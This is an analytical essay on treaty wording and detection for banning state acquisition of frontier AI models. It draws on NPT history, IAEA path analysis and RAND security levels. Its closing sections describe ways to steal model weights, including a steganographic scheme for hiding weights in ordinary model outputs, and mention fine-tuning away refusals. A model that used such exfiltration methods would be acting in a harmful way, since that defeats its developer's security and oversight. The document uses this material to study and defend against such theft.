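# Banning the acquisition of frontier AI: routes, treaty wording and detection

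## What the nuclear treaty forbids besides building a weapon

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. If a treaty were meant to keep some states from having such models, a promise not to build them would not be enough. A state could still steal or buy a finished model, train one on computers in another country, teach a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers, or further train a model that its developer has published. An acquisition ban is a promise not to obtain the forbidden thing in any of these ways, whoever built it.

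The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, divides its members into two classes and bans one of them from acquiring nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and Article II lists what these states give up. In a treaty on frontier AI, the counterpart of a non-nuclear-weapon state would be a restricted state, which has promised not to have frontier models. The counterpart of a nuclear-weapon state would be a supplier, a state or company that has such models and could pass them on.

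### The text of Articles I and II

Article II bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving nuclear weapons, or control over them, from "any transferor whatsoever", directly or indirectly. The state also may not "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, or seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The same bans cover nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as excavation. The US State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), a note that American embassies handed to other governments, explains that these are included because the technology is practically the same and a state could easily turn such a device into a weapon.

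Article I binds the suppliers. A nuclear-weapon state promises not to transfer weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and not to assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. The State Department called Article II the "obverse" of Article I. That is right for transfer and receipt and less so for the rest. As Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, observes, the symmetry ends there, since nothing in the treaty stops a nuclear-weapon state from making more weapons. (Shaker sat in the Egyptian delegation during the negotiations.)

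The clauses on help do not match either. Article I forbids a nuclear-weapon state to help another state manufacture *or otherwise acquire* a weapon, whereas Article II's ban on seeking help covers only *manufacture*. If a non-nuclear state asked a nuclear-weapon state to help it steal a warhead from a third country, the nuclear-weapon state would break Article I by helping. Under the literal wording, the state that asked would break Article II only once it had the warhead.

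The word "transfer" is ambiguous. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds two ordinary senses in the dictionary: conveying a thing from one person or place to another, and handing over possession or control of it. The choice between them has sustained a long dispute over American weapons stationed with NATO allies.

### From the Irish resolution to the final wording

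The phrase "manufacture or otherwise acquire" is older than the treaty. From 1958, Ireland brought the United Nations General Assembly a series of proposals against the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about the main concern behind them. Sokolski, in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us*, says it was American transfers to West Germany and NATO, while Shaker thinks it was countries able to build a bomb unaided. The resolution that the Assembly adopted unanimously on 4 December 1961 addressed both. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not relinquish control of their weapons and other states would undertake "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire control of such weapons".

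In that version, "otherwise acquire" covered every means of getting a weapon except manufacture, including gift, purchase and theft. According to Shaker, the words "control of" allowed the United States to vote for the text and still share the use of some weapons with its allies.

Shaker reprints two other proposals from the same autumn that were worded differently. An American disarmament programme of 25 September 1961 would have had non-nuclear states promise not to manufacture the weapons and not to "attempt to obtain control of such weapons belonging to other States". A Soviet memorandum one day later would have had them promise not to make the weapons or "obtain them from the nuclear Powers". A state that seized another's warhead would plainly break the American wording. Under the Soviet wording, it could argue that it had kept its promise, because "obtain from" suggests a willing giver.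 A state that got a warhead from a smuggler would also have an easy defence, since a smuggler is not a nuclear power. The Irish formula was wider than either proposal because it named no source.

The treaty bans receiving nuclear weapons in separate wording because of a dispute about NATO. Washington had proposed a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed jointly by several allies, and Moscow feared that this would give West Germany access to the weapons. *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025) traces the dispute through the drafts. The American draft of 17 August 1965 forbade transfer "into the national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a jointly owned fleet. The Soviet draft of 24 September forbade transfer in any form, including to the ownership or control of individual states or groups of states, and even to soldiers of non-nuclear states serving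 under an alliance's command. It also covered manufacture on other states' territory. The General Assembly then asked for a treaty "void of any loop-holes".

In March 1966 the United States tried again, defining control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet delegation objected that a country could then keep warheads on its soil, and even own them, as long as a nuclear-weapon state could veto their use.

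In the autumn of 1966, three American and three Soviet diplomats considered three options: naming the forbidden recipients (non-nuclear states, alliances, groups of states), naming none, or writing "any recipient whatsoever". President Johnson and his advisers rejected the list, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, eventually accepted "any recipient whatsoever". The definition of control was dropped during the talks. When the two governments submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, Article II already had its final wording.

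The old Irish phrase therefore survived next to a newer and much more heavily negotiated clause on receipt, but the word "control" moved from after "otherwise acquire" to the receipt clause.

### What "otherwise acquire" still covers

The treaty does not define the phrase, so its meaning has to come from its place in the article. Buying a weapon seems to fall under the clause on receipt, because a sale is a form of transfer and the buyer is the recipient. In 1967 Egypt proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" to the ban on transfer. Its delegate explained that a transfer might be a gift or "made against payment", might be permanent or temporary, and might convey full ownership or only some of its attributes. According to Shaker, the American and Soviet delegates answered that the article already covered every form of transfer.

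The same clause also covers black-market transfers. Malta had complained that the early drafts ignored transfers to individuals and non-state bodies. Shaker reads "any recipient" and "any transferor" to include private persons and companies as well as governments. Gerard Smith, then director of the US arms control agency, explained in 1969 that the words "directly or indirectly" were meant to stop evasion through an intermediary outside the treaty.

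The receipt clause does not cover a weapon that nobody handed over. A state whose agents steal a warhead has not received it from a transferor in any normal sense of the word. Neither has a state whose army captures one from a depot, or whose navy raises a lost bomb from the seabed and keeps it. Each has certainly acquired a weapon, however. On this reading, Article II covers theft, capture and finding only through the phrase "otherwise acquire", so the phrase is not redundant.

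This reading is inferred from the text, and the negotiators may not have had it in mind. They were arguing about alliances, and may have kept the phrase out of habit or for safety, content for it to overlap with receipt. Later usage doesn't settle the point. PAX's *Getting nuclear weapons* (2017), a brief from a Dutch peace organisation, treats acquisition and transfer as separate ways of getting a weapon that one has not made. But it also discusses the financing of weapons under acquisition, which shows how broadly the word can be used but little about what it meant in 1968.

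If "otherwise acquire" also covers purchase, a buyer breaks two promises and a thief breaks one, but both are in breach, so the overlap matters little. The wording matters more for control. Suppose a state steals the codes for another country's missile and can now fire it without moving it. Nobody has transferred control, so the receipt clause does not apply, and on a strict reading the state has not acquired a weapon either. Article II as adopted arguably does not cover this case, though the 1961 formula, which included "acquire control of", would have.

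The United States told its allies that the treaty "would no longer be controlling" once there was a decision to go to war. If so, the ban on capturing a warhead would lapse just when capture became likely. Hood rejects the American view because Article X lets a state facing extraordinary events withdraw on three months' notice. A treaty that lapsed by itself in wartime would hardly need that procedure. Hood's argument seems stronger.

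Article I may also cover a nuclear-weapon state that lets its weapons be stolen. Egypt warned in 1966 that a weapon might change hands through a nuclear power's negligence, but the final text contains no clause on the subject. Shaker nevertheless adopts a definition from the lawyer Eric Stein, under which a nuclear-weapon state may not allow enough access to its weapons for anyone else to take them away. On that view, a government can break Article I by guarding its warheads badly, even if it didn't intend to give one up.

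### Succession and the idea of a united Europe

Succession, in which one state replaces another and inherits what it had, fits this reading less well. For example, the negotiators argued about whether a single European state, formed by France or the United Kingdom merging with its neighbours, could keep the bomb even though it would include West Germany and Italy.

In 1966 the Soviet delegation objected that a single nuclear power could turn itself into an association of states, so that two, three or more nuclear powers replaced one. American delegates called the fear "fanciful". They argued that a government would hardly give up its whole arsenal to an association of states without a profound change in the political relations between them.

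Washington set out the compromise in written answers to its allies, which it also showed to the Soviet Union and other key delegations, none of which objected. According to these answers, the treaty "would not bar succession by a new federated European state" to the nuclear status of one of its former members. The new state would have to control all its external security, including defence and related foreign policy, but could leave other matters to its member states. The treaty would still forbid transferring weapons to a joint body of separate states.

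Shaker finds this well founded, because the new state succeeds to the status of the old one and "no transfer takes place". By the same logic, France and the United Kingdom could merge with each other, or either could merge with a non-nuclear country, if the result was one state with one defence and one foreign policy. Italy and West Germany both signed in 1969 on the stated understanding that the treaty did not hamper European unification.

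The receipt clause therefore does not cover a federated Europe. Under the American answer, neither does "otherwise acquire", because the case falls outside Article II altogether. Although the Germans would, in the everyday sense, have come to share in a nuclear arsenal, West Germany, the party that made the promise, would no longer exist as a separate state, and its successor would be a nuclear-weapon state from the start. On this reading, "otherwise acquire" covers succession only where a state inherits warheads but is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

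A break-up could produce such a state more easily than a merger. Egypt's delegate asked in 1966 what would become of the weapons if a nuclear-armed organisation dissolved, and whether its members would divide them. Something close to this happened when the Soviet Union broke up with warheads in several of its republics. Selezneva notes that the warheads were later withdrawn, which removed the problem in practice. The question is more likely to arise for AI, because companies hold most frontier models, and companies often merge, split and change owners.

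### Ingredients, manufacture and the inspectors

In an aide-memoire of November 1967, the Swiss government argued that mining uranium, enriching it, extracting plutonium from nuclear fuel, and making fuel elements or heavy water did not amount to manufacturing or otherwise acquiring a weapon, as long as the purpose was civil. It sought confirmation from the treaty's two drafters. Under the Swiss reading, "manufacture or otherwise acquire" covers the weapon itself but not its ingredients, although getting the ingredients is a large part of the work of building a bomb.

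It was harder to settle where manufacture begins. Alva Myrdal of Sweden compared it to a ladder with many rungs and asked on which rung the ban should sit. William Foster, director of the US arms control agency, gave the lasting answer when he told the Senate that facts showing an activity was aimed at a nuclear explosive would tend to show a breach. A prototype would count as manufacture, as would parts useful only in an explosive. Enrichment or a stockpile of nuclear material for a peaceful programme would not in itself be a violation if it was under inspection. James Acton objects in *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) that nobody can establish peaceful intent in practice. Stealing or buying a finished warhead does not raise this problem, because a warhead has only one use.

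The trouble with a finished warhead is noticing it. Article III of the treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the inspections and record checks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. These follow "source or special fissionable material", chiefly uranium and plutonium, through a country's peaceful nuclear activities. The method resembles bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors compare the books with what they measure:

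missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80 should end it with 520. If the inspectors find only 512, someone has to explain the other 8 kilograms, whether as measurement error or as something else.

If the same country bought or stole a warhead, the plant would still hold its 520 kilograms and the sum would still come to zero, because the plutonium in the warhead came from a foreign arsenal and never passed through the plant. The safeguards can therefore reveal a state that is diverting material to make a bomb, but not one that has obtained a finished bomb. Article III does not oblige the nuclear-weapon states to open their arsenals to the IAEA, so there is no international record that would show a warhead missing from one of them. Discovery would depend on intelligence work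 or on the previous owner, which can count its warheads and find one missing.

### How a frontier model is made, kept and copied

A frontier model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. The weights start as random values. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the program as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the program predicts the next token, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold most of what the model can do. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and reinforce whatever led to good answers.

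The work takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres and running for weeks or months. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single sum or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and running the finished model at about 2. Take a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens as round figures:

training: 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

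running: 2 × 10¹² FLOP for each token

Training such a model takes as much computation as using it to read or write 60 trillion tokens. Many designs use only part of their weights for any one token, which lowers the computation needed for both training and use. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip the training and the research behind the model, and needs only enough chips to run it.

A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a pocket-sized drive. To use the model, a company loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips. A company with many customers runs copies in several data centres at once.

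Most customers never receive a model's weights. They send requests through an application programming interface (API) and get answers, while the model stays on machines that its owner controls. The owner can refuse a customer, keep records or switch the service off. Some developers instead publish the weights, and such models are called open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it by further training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

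The most important difference between a warhead and an AI model is that a model can be copied without the owner losing it. A government that gives away a warhead has one fewer, and a stolen warhead leaves a gap in the depot. But a supplier that hands over a copy of a model's weights still has its own, and a thief who copies them leaves the original untouched. The owner's own count, the one safeguard left for a stolen warhead, is therefore no help with a stolen model. Recovering a stolen model also achieves less than recovering a warhead, because the state that returns the file may have kept copies or passed them on to others.

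## Listing the routes to a frontier model

A drafter can list the routes to a frontier model by adapting acquisition path analysis, a procedure that nuclear inspectors use. Before the IAEA plans its inspections in a country, its analysts work out the plausible ways that country could get material for a bomb. This is more methodical than listing routes from memory. A drafter who did that would probably remember theft and purchase, but could easily miss a route that no state has tried yet.

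### How the IAEA lists paths to a bomb

An acquisition path is a series of steps that leaves a country with enough nuclear material, in metal form, for one weapon. The IAEA puts the amount at roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a country with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The country could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to make plutonium, and separate the plutonium in another hidden facility. The IAEA would then set four objectives, one for detecting each step. Its analysts judge only whether the country could follow this path, not whether it wants a bomb.

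*Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) reports that the IAEA's internal guide divides the analysis into four stages. Analysts gather what they know about a country's nuclear industry, draw the plausible paths, assess how well the country could carry out each step, and estimate how long each path would take. A path counts as plausible if the country could complete it within five years. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (Renda, Kim and colleagues) lists five kinds of step: producing raw uranium or thorium at home, diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, working in a hidden plant, and secretly importing material.

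This analysis covers obtaining the material but not turning it into a weapon, so none of its paths includes a stolen or purchased warhead. An AI version also has to cover obtaining a finished copy of the weights, because that is one of the things a state is most likely to attempt.

### The formal version

*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes a three-step procedure intended to give the same result whoever carries it out.

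The analysts begin with a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a form of material, such as spent fuel or plutonium metal, and each edge is a process that turns one form into another. They start from the IAEA's general catalogue of nuclear processes and remove those that do not apply to the country. If it has no declared enrichment plant, for example, they delete the edges for misusing one, but they keep hidden enrichment for every country. Experts then grade each edge from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost, and the edge's weight is the average of the three grades.

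Next, a computer program extracts all the paths. It follows one chain of edges to the end, goes back to the last fork, tries the next branch, and continues until no branches remain. The sum of the weights along a path measures how unattractive the path is. The program keeps even the unattractive paths, since a state might choose a harder path that nobody was watching.

The last step is a strategic assessment, which treats the state and the inspectorate as players in a game. The state chooses one of the paths or complies with the treaty, and the inspectorate chooses which steps to watch. The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Watching only the easiest path is unlikely to be part of an equilibrium, because the state would do better by switching to the next easiest. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the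 IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tested the whole procedure on an invented country.

There is some precedent for using the method on objects other than nuclear material. Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015), in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, describe a workshop about two imaginary nuclear powers that had each agreed to deploy no more than 500 warheads. The nodes were the statuses a warhead can have, such as reserve or deployed, and one path to cheating was to load declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft. Participants found they had to define the violation before they could draw useful paths. Allen and colleagues also keep permitted activities in the graph but give them a detection probability of zero, because nobody needs to monitor what the treaty allows.

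### A graph for frontier models

The AI graph has six nodes: chips, data and methods, API outputs, open weights, a copy of closed weights (weights the developer has not published), and a working frontier model. Each of its six edges either connects nodes or brings something in from outside the graph.

| Edge | What the state needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Home training | Its own chips, data and methods | A working frontier model |
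| Foreign-hosted training | Data and methods, chips in another country | A working frontier model |
| Theft | Access to a supplier's weights | A copy of closed weights |
| Purchase | A willing seller | A copy of closed weights |
| Distillation (training on another model's answers) | API outputs, chips | A working frontier model |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Open weights, new training material, chips | A working frontier model |

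Home training corresponds to manufacture, and a ban on manufacture might miss the other five routes. A state can also recruit staff who know a laboratory's methods, or steal its code and research notes. These supply data and methods for training, but not a trained model.

In Listner and colleagues' nuclear graph, each edge starts from a single node, but training a model takes chips, data and methods together. The AI graph therefore has to allow edges with several starting points, and the program must check that the state has everything an edge requires.

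Stolen or purchased weights also need chips to run, so every route to a working model requires chips. This requirement could become more important if developers come to improve their models mainly by using more computation on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that, in that case, a thief who wanted to use a stolen model as widely as today's leading models are used would spend much more on running it than its training had cost.

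Some treaties would create another route. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a group of allied countries train a frontier model together and perhaps give copies to licensed companies in the participating states. Inspectors would then have to make sure that a licensed company did not copy the model, pass it on or fine-tune it to give it dangerous abilities, much as nuclear inspectors check that a power plant does not divert its uranium.

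The nodes can also change without any action by the restricted state. If a foreign company publishes a better open-weight model, the state moves closer to the frontier without breaking any promise. The nuclear analysis has no real equivalent, because a country's stock of uranium does not grow when someone else publishes something.

### Eight paths with invented costs

The invented scores below illustrate what an automatic search adds. A higher score means more money, time and difficulty combined for a restricted state.

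- Data and methods cost 5. API outputs, which can replace them, cost 1.
- Enough chips to train a model from scratch cost 8, and can also run it afterwards. Enough chips only to run or fine-tune one cost 2.
- A training run costs 3 on the state's own chips and 4 on rented chips abroad. Fine-tuning costs 2.
- Closed weights cost 6 to steal and 4 to buy. Open weights are free.

If the state fine-tunes only at home and wants to run the finished model there, the search finds eight paths.

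| Path | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an open model on API outputs | 1 + 2 + 2 | 5 |
| Purchase | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| Distillation on rented foreign chips | 1 + 4 + 2 | 7 |
| Theft | 6 + 2 | 8 |
| Fine-tuning an open model on the state's own data | 5 + 2 + 2 | 9 |
| Foreign-hosted training | 5 + 4 + 2 | 11 |
| Distillation on home chips | 1 + 8 + 3 | 12 |
| Home training | 5 + 8 + 3 | 16 |

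Two of the three cheapest paths combine routes. The cheapest starts with an open-weight model and improves it with distilled outputs, so the state does not have to pay for a full training run or for its own data and methods. A treaty that banned only theft and purchase would still allow this path. So would a treaty that banned training a model from scratch on another model's outputs and, separately, fine-tuning an open model on one's own data.

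The ranking of the routes depends heavily on the invented numbers. If fine-tuning were assigned 6 instead of 2, the combined path would total 9 and drop to fourth place. The list would stay the same, and it is more useful than the ranking to someone drafting a ban.

Listing the routes also helps in deciding what to monitor. The IAEA ranks its objectives partly by how many paths each one covers. Of the eight paths here, three involve API outputs, two involve open weights, and all eight involve chips. That favours watching chips, although a state may have many legitimate reasons to own the small number needed for fine-tuning.

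The IAEA also considers how close a material is to being usable in a weapon. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel. A copy of closed weights is more like the metal. It is ready to run, so inspectors would have little time to detect it before it was used.

A state may also pursue several routes at once, or switch between them. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) examines how ten states chose between uranium and plutonium. The United States and the Soviet Union developed both, while Pakistan and some other states switched from the route they had first explored. Relations with other governments and smuggling networks influenced the choice far more than uranium resources did. A restricted state might likewise choose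 its route to a frontier model based mainly on who is willing to help.

Analysts have found simultaneous paths harder to model. In *Acquisition Pathway Analysis using Fuel Cycle Simulators*, Mummah, Bahran and colleagues (2019) hoped to study them by simulating a country's whole nuclear industry, but their simulator did not yet represent plants in enough detail.

For AI, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models how long others take to acquire a model that its developer has withheld. It treats acquisition as one random process, and suggests that later work separate leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release, each with its own hazard, or chance of happening in a given period. If the hazards are constant and independent, they add up. Take invented rates of 0.1 a year for leakage, 0.1 for theft, 0.2 for independent development and 0.4 for foreign release:

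average wait = 1 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 1.25 years

average wait without theft = 1 / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 1.43 years

Stopping theft completely would gain about two months. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a state that could no longer steal a model would put more effort into the other routes.

### When the risk of detection deters

The strategic assessment leads to a simple condition for deterrence. Suppose that success on a path is worth v to the state, that being caught costs it s, and that the inspectorate catches it with probability p. Complying is worth 0 if there are no false alarms. On average, cheating is then worth

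(1 − p)v − ps

The state gains nothing by cheating if this is zero or less:

v − pv − ps ≤ 0

v ≤ p(v + s)

p ≥ v / (v + s)

With v = 1 and s = 4, the inspectorate needs a detection probability of at least 1/5. With v = 3 and s = 2, it needs at least 3/5. A more valuable prize and a weaker penalty therefore require much better detection. The condition must hold for every path, because the state needs only one that is worth the risk.

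Listner and colleagues give the easiest path a value of 1 and reduce the value of the others in proportion to their length. In the example above, home training would have a value of 5/16, or about 0.31, and with s = 4 a detection probability of 0.07 would deter it. This method is convenient for ranking paths but doubtful for AI, because a state that trains its own model also learns how to build the next one, while a state that steals one has to steal again when it becomes outdated. Home training could well be worth more to a state than theft, even though it is harder.

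Several modest chances of detection along a path can add up to enough. If inspectors have a 0.1 chance of noticing one step and an independent 0.15 chance of noticing another, the chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.235

which is above the 0.2 needed in the first case. But permitted steps contribute nothing. If the treaty lets the state download open models, use foreign APIs and own a few chips, then on the cheapest path in the example the whole 0.2 has to come from detecting the fine-tuning.

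False alarms make deterrence harder. If a compliant state faces a false accusation with probability α, at a cost f, complying is worth −αf and the condition becomes

p ≥ (v + αf) / (v + s)

For v = 1, s = 4, f = 2 and α = 0.1, the required probability rises from 0.2 to 0.24, because a state that expects trouble even when it complies has less reason to comply.

The condition also applies only if a state that is caught loses the model, but the state may keep a copy. If it keeps the full value v and suffers only the penalty s, cheating is worth v − ps, and the condition becomes p ≥ v/s. The first case then requires a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.2. The second requires 1.5, which is impossible. A penalty smaller than the value of the model cannot deter such a state even if detection is certain.

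All of this requires an estimate of p, and Listner and colleagues call estimating it for hidden facilities and secret imports an unsolved task. For declared plants, they say, the full set of inspections can reach a detection probability of 90 per cent. They suggest four ways of getting a figure for hidden activity:

- Analysts could assume the same 90 per cent, though they could hardly check it.
- They could calculate from the clues that a hidden plant would leave, but would first need to know how likely the country was to build one.
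- They could count past successes and failures, of which there are few.
- They could estimate the errors at each of the five stages of intelligence work, from planning to reporting. If each stage independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing the activity, the overall chance of detection would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

Even the IAEA may not aim for a particular probability of detecting undeclared nuclear activities. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggest that it would set targets for how often analysts look for them. Such targets would measure effort but not the chance of finding hidden activity, which remains unknown.

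Counting past cases would work even less well for theft of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Perhaps nobody had stolen a leading model by then, or nobody had noticed or announced a theft, and these two explanations imply very different values of p.

### How far to trust estimates of time

The European Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, has criticised another part of the method, its estimates of how long a path takes. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed the proposed versions and the historical evidence, and concluded that these estimates can be "fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias". Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) had earlier made a similar complaint about estimates of a country's technical ability, and called for a sounder basis for deciding which paths are plausible.

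The errors can be as large as the five-year limit. Renda and colleagues cite research on American intelligence estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, which suggests that a capability judged to be five years away may already exist. They also cite the Manhattan Project, which did nearly two decades' worth of peacetime work in less than half that time by speeding up steps and running them in parallel. Estimates are more reliable for diverting material from a known plant, where the equipment is fixed, than for a hidden programme, where almost everything can vary.

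The IAEA has since tried to make the analysis more consistent. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that lets the agency's teams use the same path-coverage standards for every country. This should reduce arbitrary differences between teams, but it does not correct bad time estimates.

For AI the criticism is more serious in most respects. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold each year. If that trend continued for five years, the cost would fall about a thousandfold, and a training run that is a thousand times too expensive today would count as plausible. But the frontier also moves, so a model that matches today's best might be far behind by then. The analyst has to forecast both training costs and the frontier, and for fine-tuning also has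 to guess what other companies will publish.

Training on a known set of chips is an exception. The example run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about

1.2 × 10²⁶ / (5 × 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 6 × 10⁶ seconds

or ten weeks. An inspector who knew the number of chips could be fairly confident in that figure, though not in how long the state would need to learn the methods.

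A sensible AI version would therefore drop the five-year limit and list every technically possible path. Analysts would still need to estimate how long each path would take in order to decide how often to inspect, and would have to revise those estimates at least every year.

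## Theft of weights

A restricted state that steals a frontier model's weights has very little left to build. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things a thief needs: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which determines how the weights combine. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the stolen file. If the owner encrypts the file, the thief also needs the key, or has to copy the weights while a machine is using them.

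The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up one terabyte, so a single server with eight chips, each with 150 gigabytes of memory, could hold it. Training it took 50,000 chips. A state that wanted to run the model for millions of people would need many more than eight chips, but a team of hackers or weapons designers might not.

A thief who steals the weights gets the finished model at once, perhaps before its developer has released it, whereas distillation usually produces only an imitation. The developer cannot cut off the thief's access or read the thief's requests, and further training can remove the model's refusals to help with dangerous work.

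A thief learns relatively little from a stolen model about how to build the next one. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them, but that most of the know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads. They also report that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, training an equally good model two years after the theft would take about an eighth of the computation.

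### The ways in

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of attack, most of which have already been used against real systems. For the purposes of a treaty, they fall roughly into four groups.

An insider may copy the weights for money, under blackmail, or because a foreign service placed them in the job. Network intruders exploit software flaws, steal passwords, or look for a second copy that the owner guards less carefully. Supply-chain attackers compromise something the laboratory buys or downloads. VentureBeat reported that in May 2026 a self-spreading malicious program reached two OpenAI employees' devices through such an attack. Physical attacks range from planting a doctored cable to an armed break-in, and RAND's list also includes a military takeover.

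Strong protection against one group of attackers does not make up for weak protection against another. RAND's experts broadly agreed about the threat from insiders and ordinary hackers, but agreed much less about what the most capable states can do, and those states are the attackers that matter most here.

### Security levels

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

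| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, and under it even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time, and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

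Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for weights, and add a parallel scale for know-how. Neither scale is binding. By 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in which they promised stronger security for more capable models, but RAND found that such policies did not yet include concrete security plans. A treaty against theft by states would have to aim for at least SL4, since SL3 only covers criminals and insiders.

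### Counting data instead of copies

Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but a theft of weights leaves nothing missing. Suppose a developer has 12 registered copies of a model, makes 3 more and deletes 1. An inspector should find 14 copies, and will find 14 even if someone has stolen the model, because the thief's copy was never on the register.

What an inspector can measure is the data leaving the building:

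unexplained data = all outgoing data − data in approved traffic

This works best when the connection is slow. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10¹² bits, so sending them takes

at 100 megabits a second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

at 1 megabit a second: 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models work decently at 4 bits per weight and that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. Together these reductions leave 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, which would take under 3 hours to send on the faster line and 12 days on the slower one. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its actual size.

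One of RAND's options at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights, as long as the total output stays below, for example, 1 per cent of the model's size a year. At SL4, a hardware limit of perhaps 5 per cent a year covers every connection. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so even the 125-gigabyte version would take two and a half years to steal.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher might get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to take the full terabyte. An intruder controlling all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two and a half months for the smaller version. The quota protects well against one dishonest employee but much less well against a state that has taken over the whole account system.

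Limiting output is harder for a busy public service. If a token is about 4 bytes of text, a limit of 50 gigabytes a year allows only about 400 tokens a second, far too few for millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different machines, because a tight limit is workable for a research server but not for a popular chatbot.

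Network limits also do nothing about a drive in someone's pocket. For that reason SL4 bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines.

### Data hidden in ordinary answers

On a server with heavy traffic, a thief could hide the weights inside the model's answers to customers. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to detect it.

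A thief who controls the server can hide stolen weights in the model's ordinary answers, because a model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. The server normally picks one at random, weighted by probability. The thief can instead make it pick the token that encodes the next piece of the weights file, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers. If each token carried 2 hidden bits, sending a 1-terabyte file would take 4 trillion tokens. The accomplice would probably need many accounts, but would never have to open a suspicious connection.

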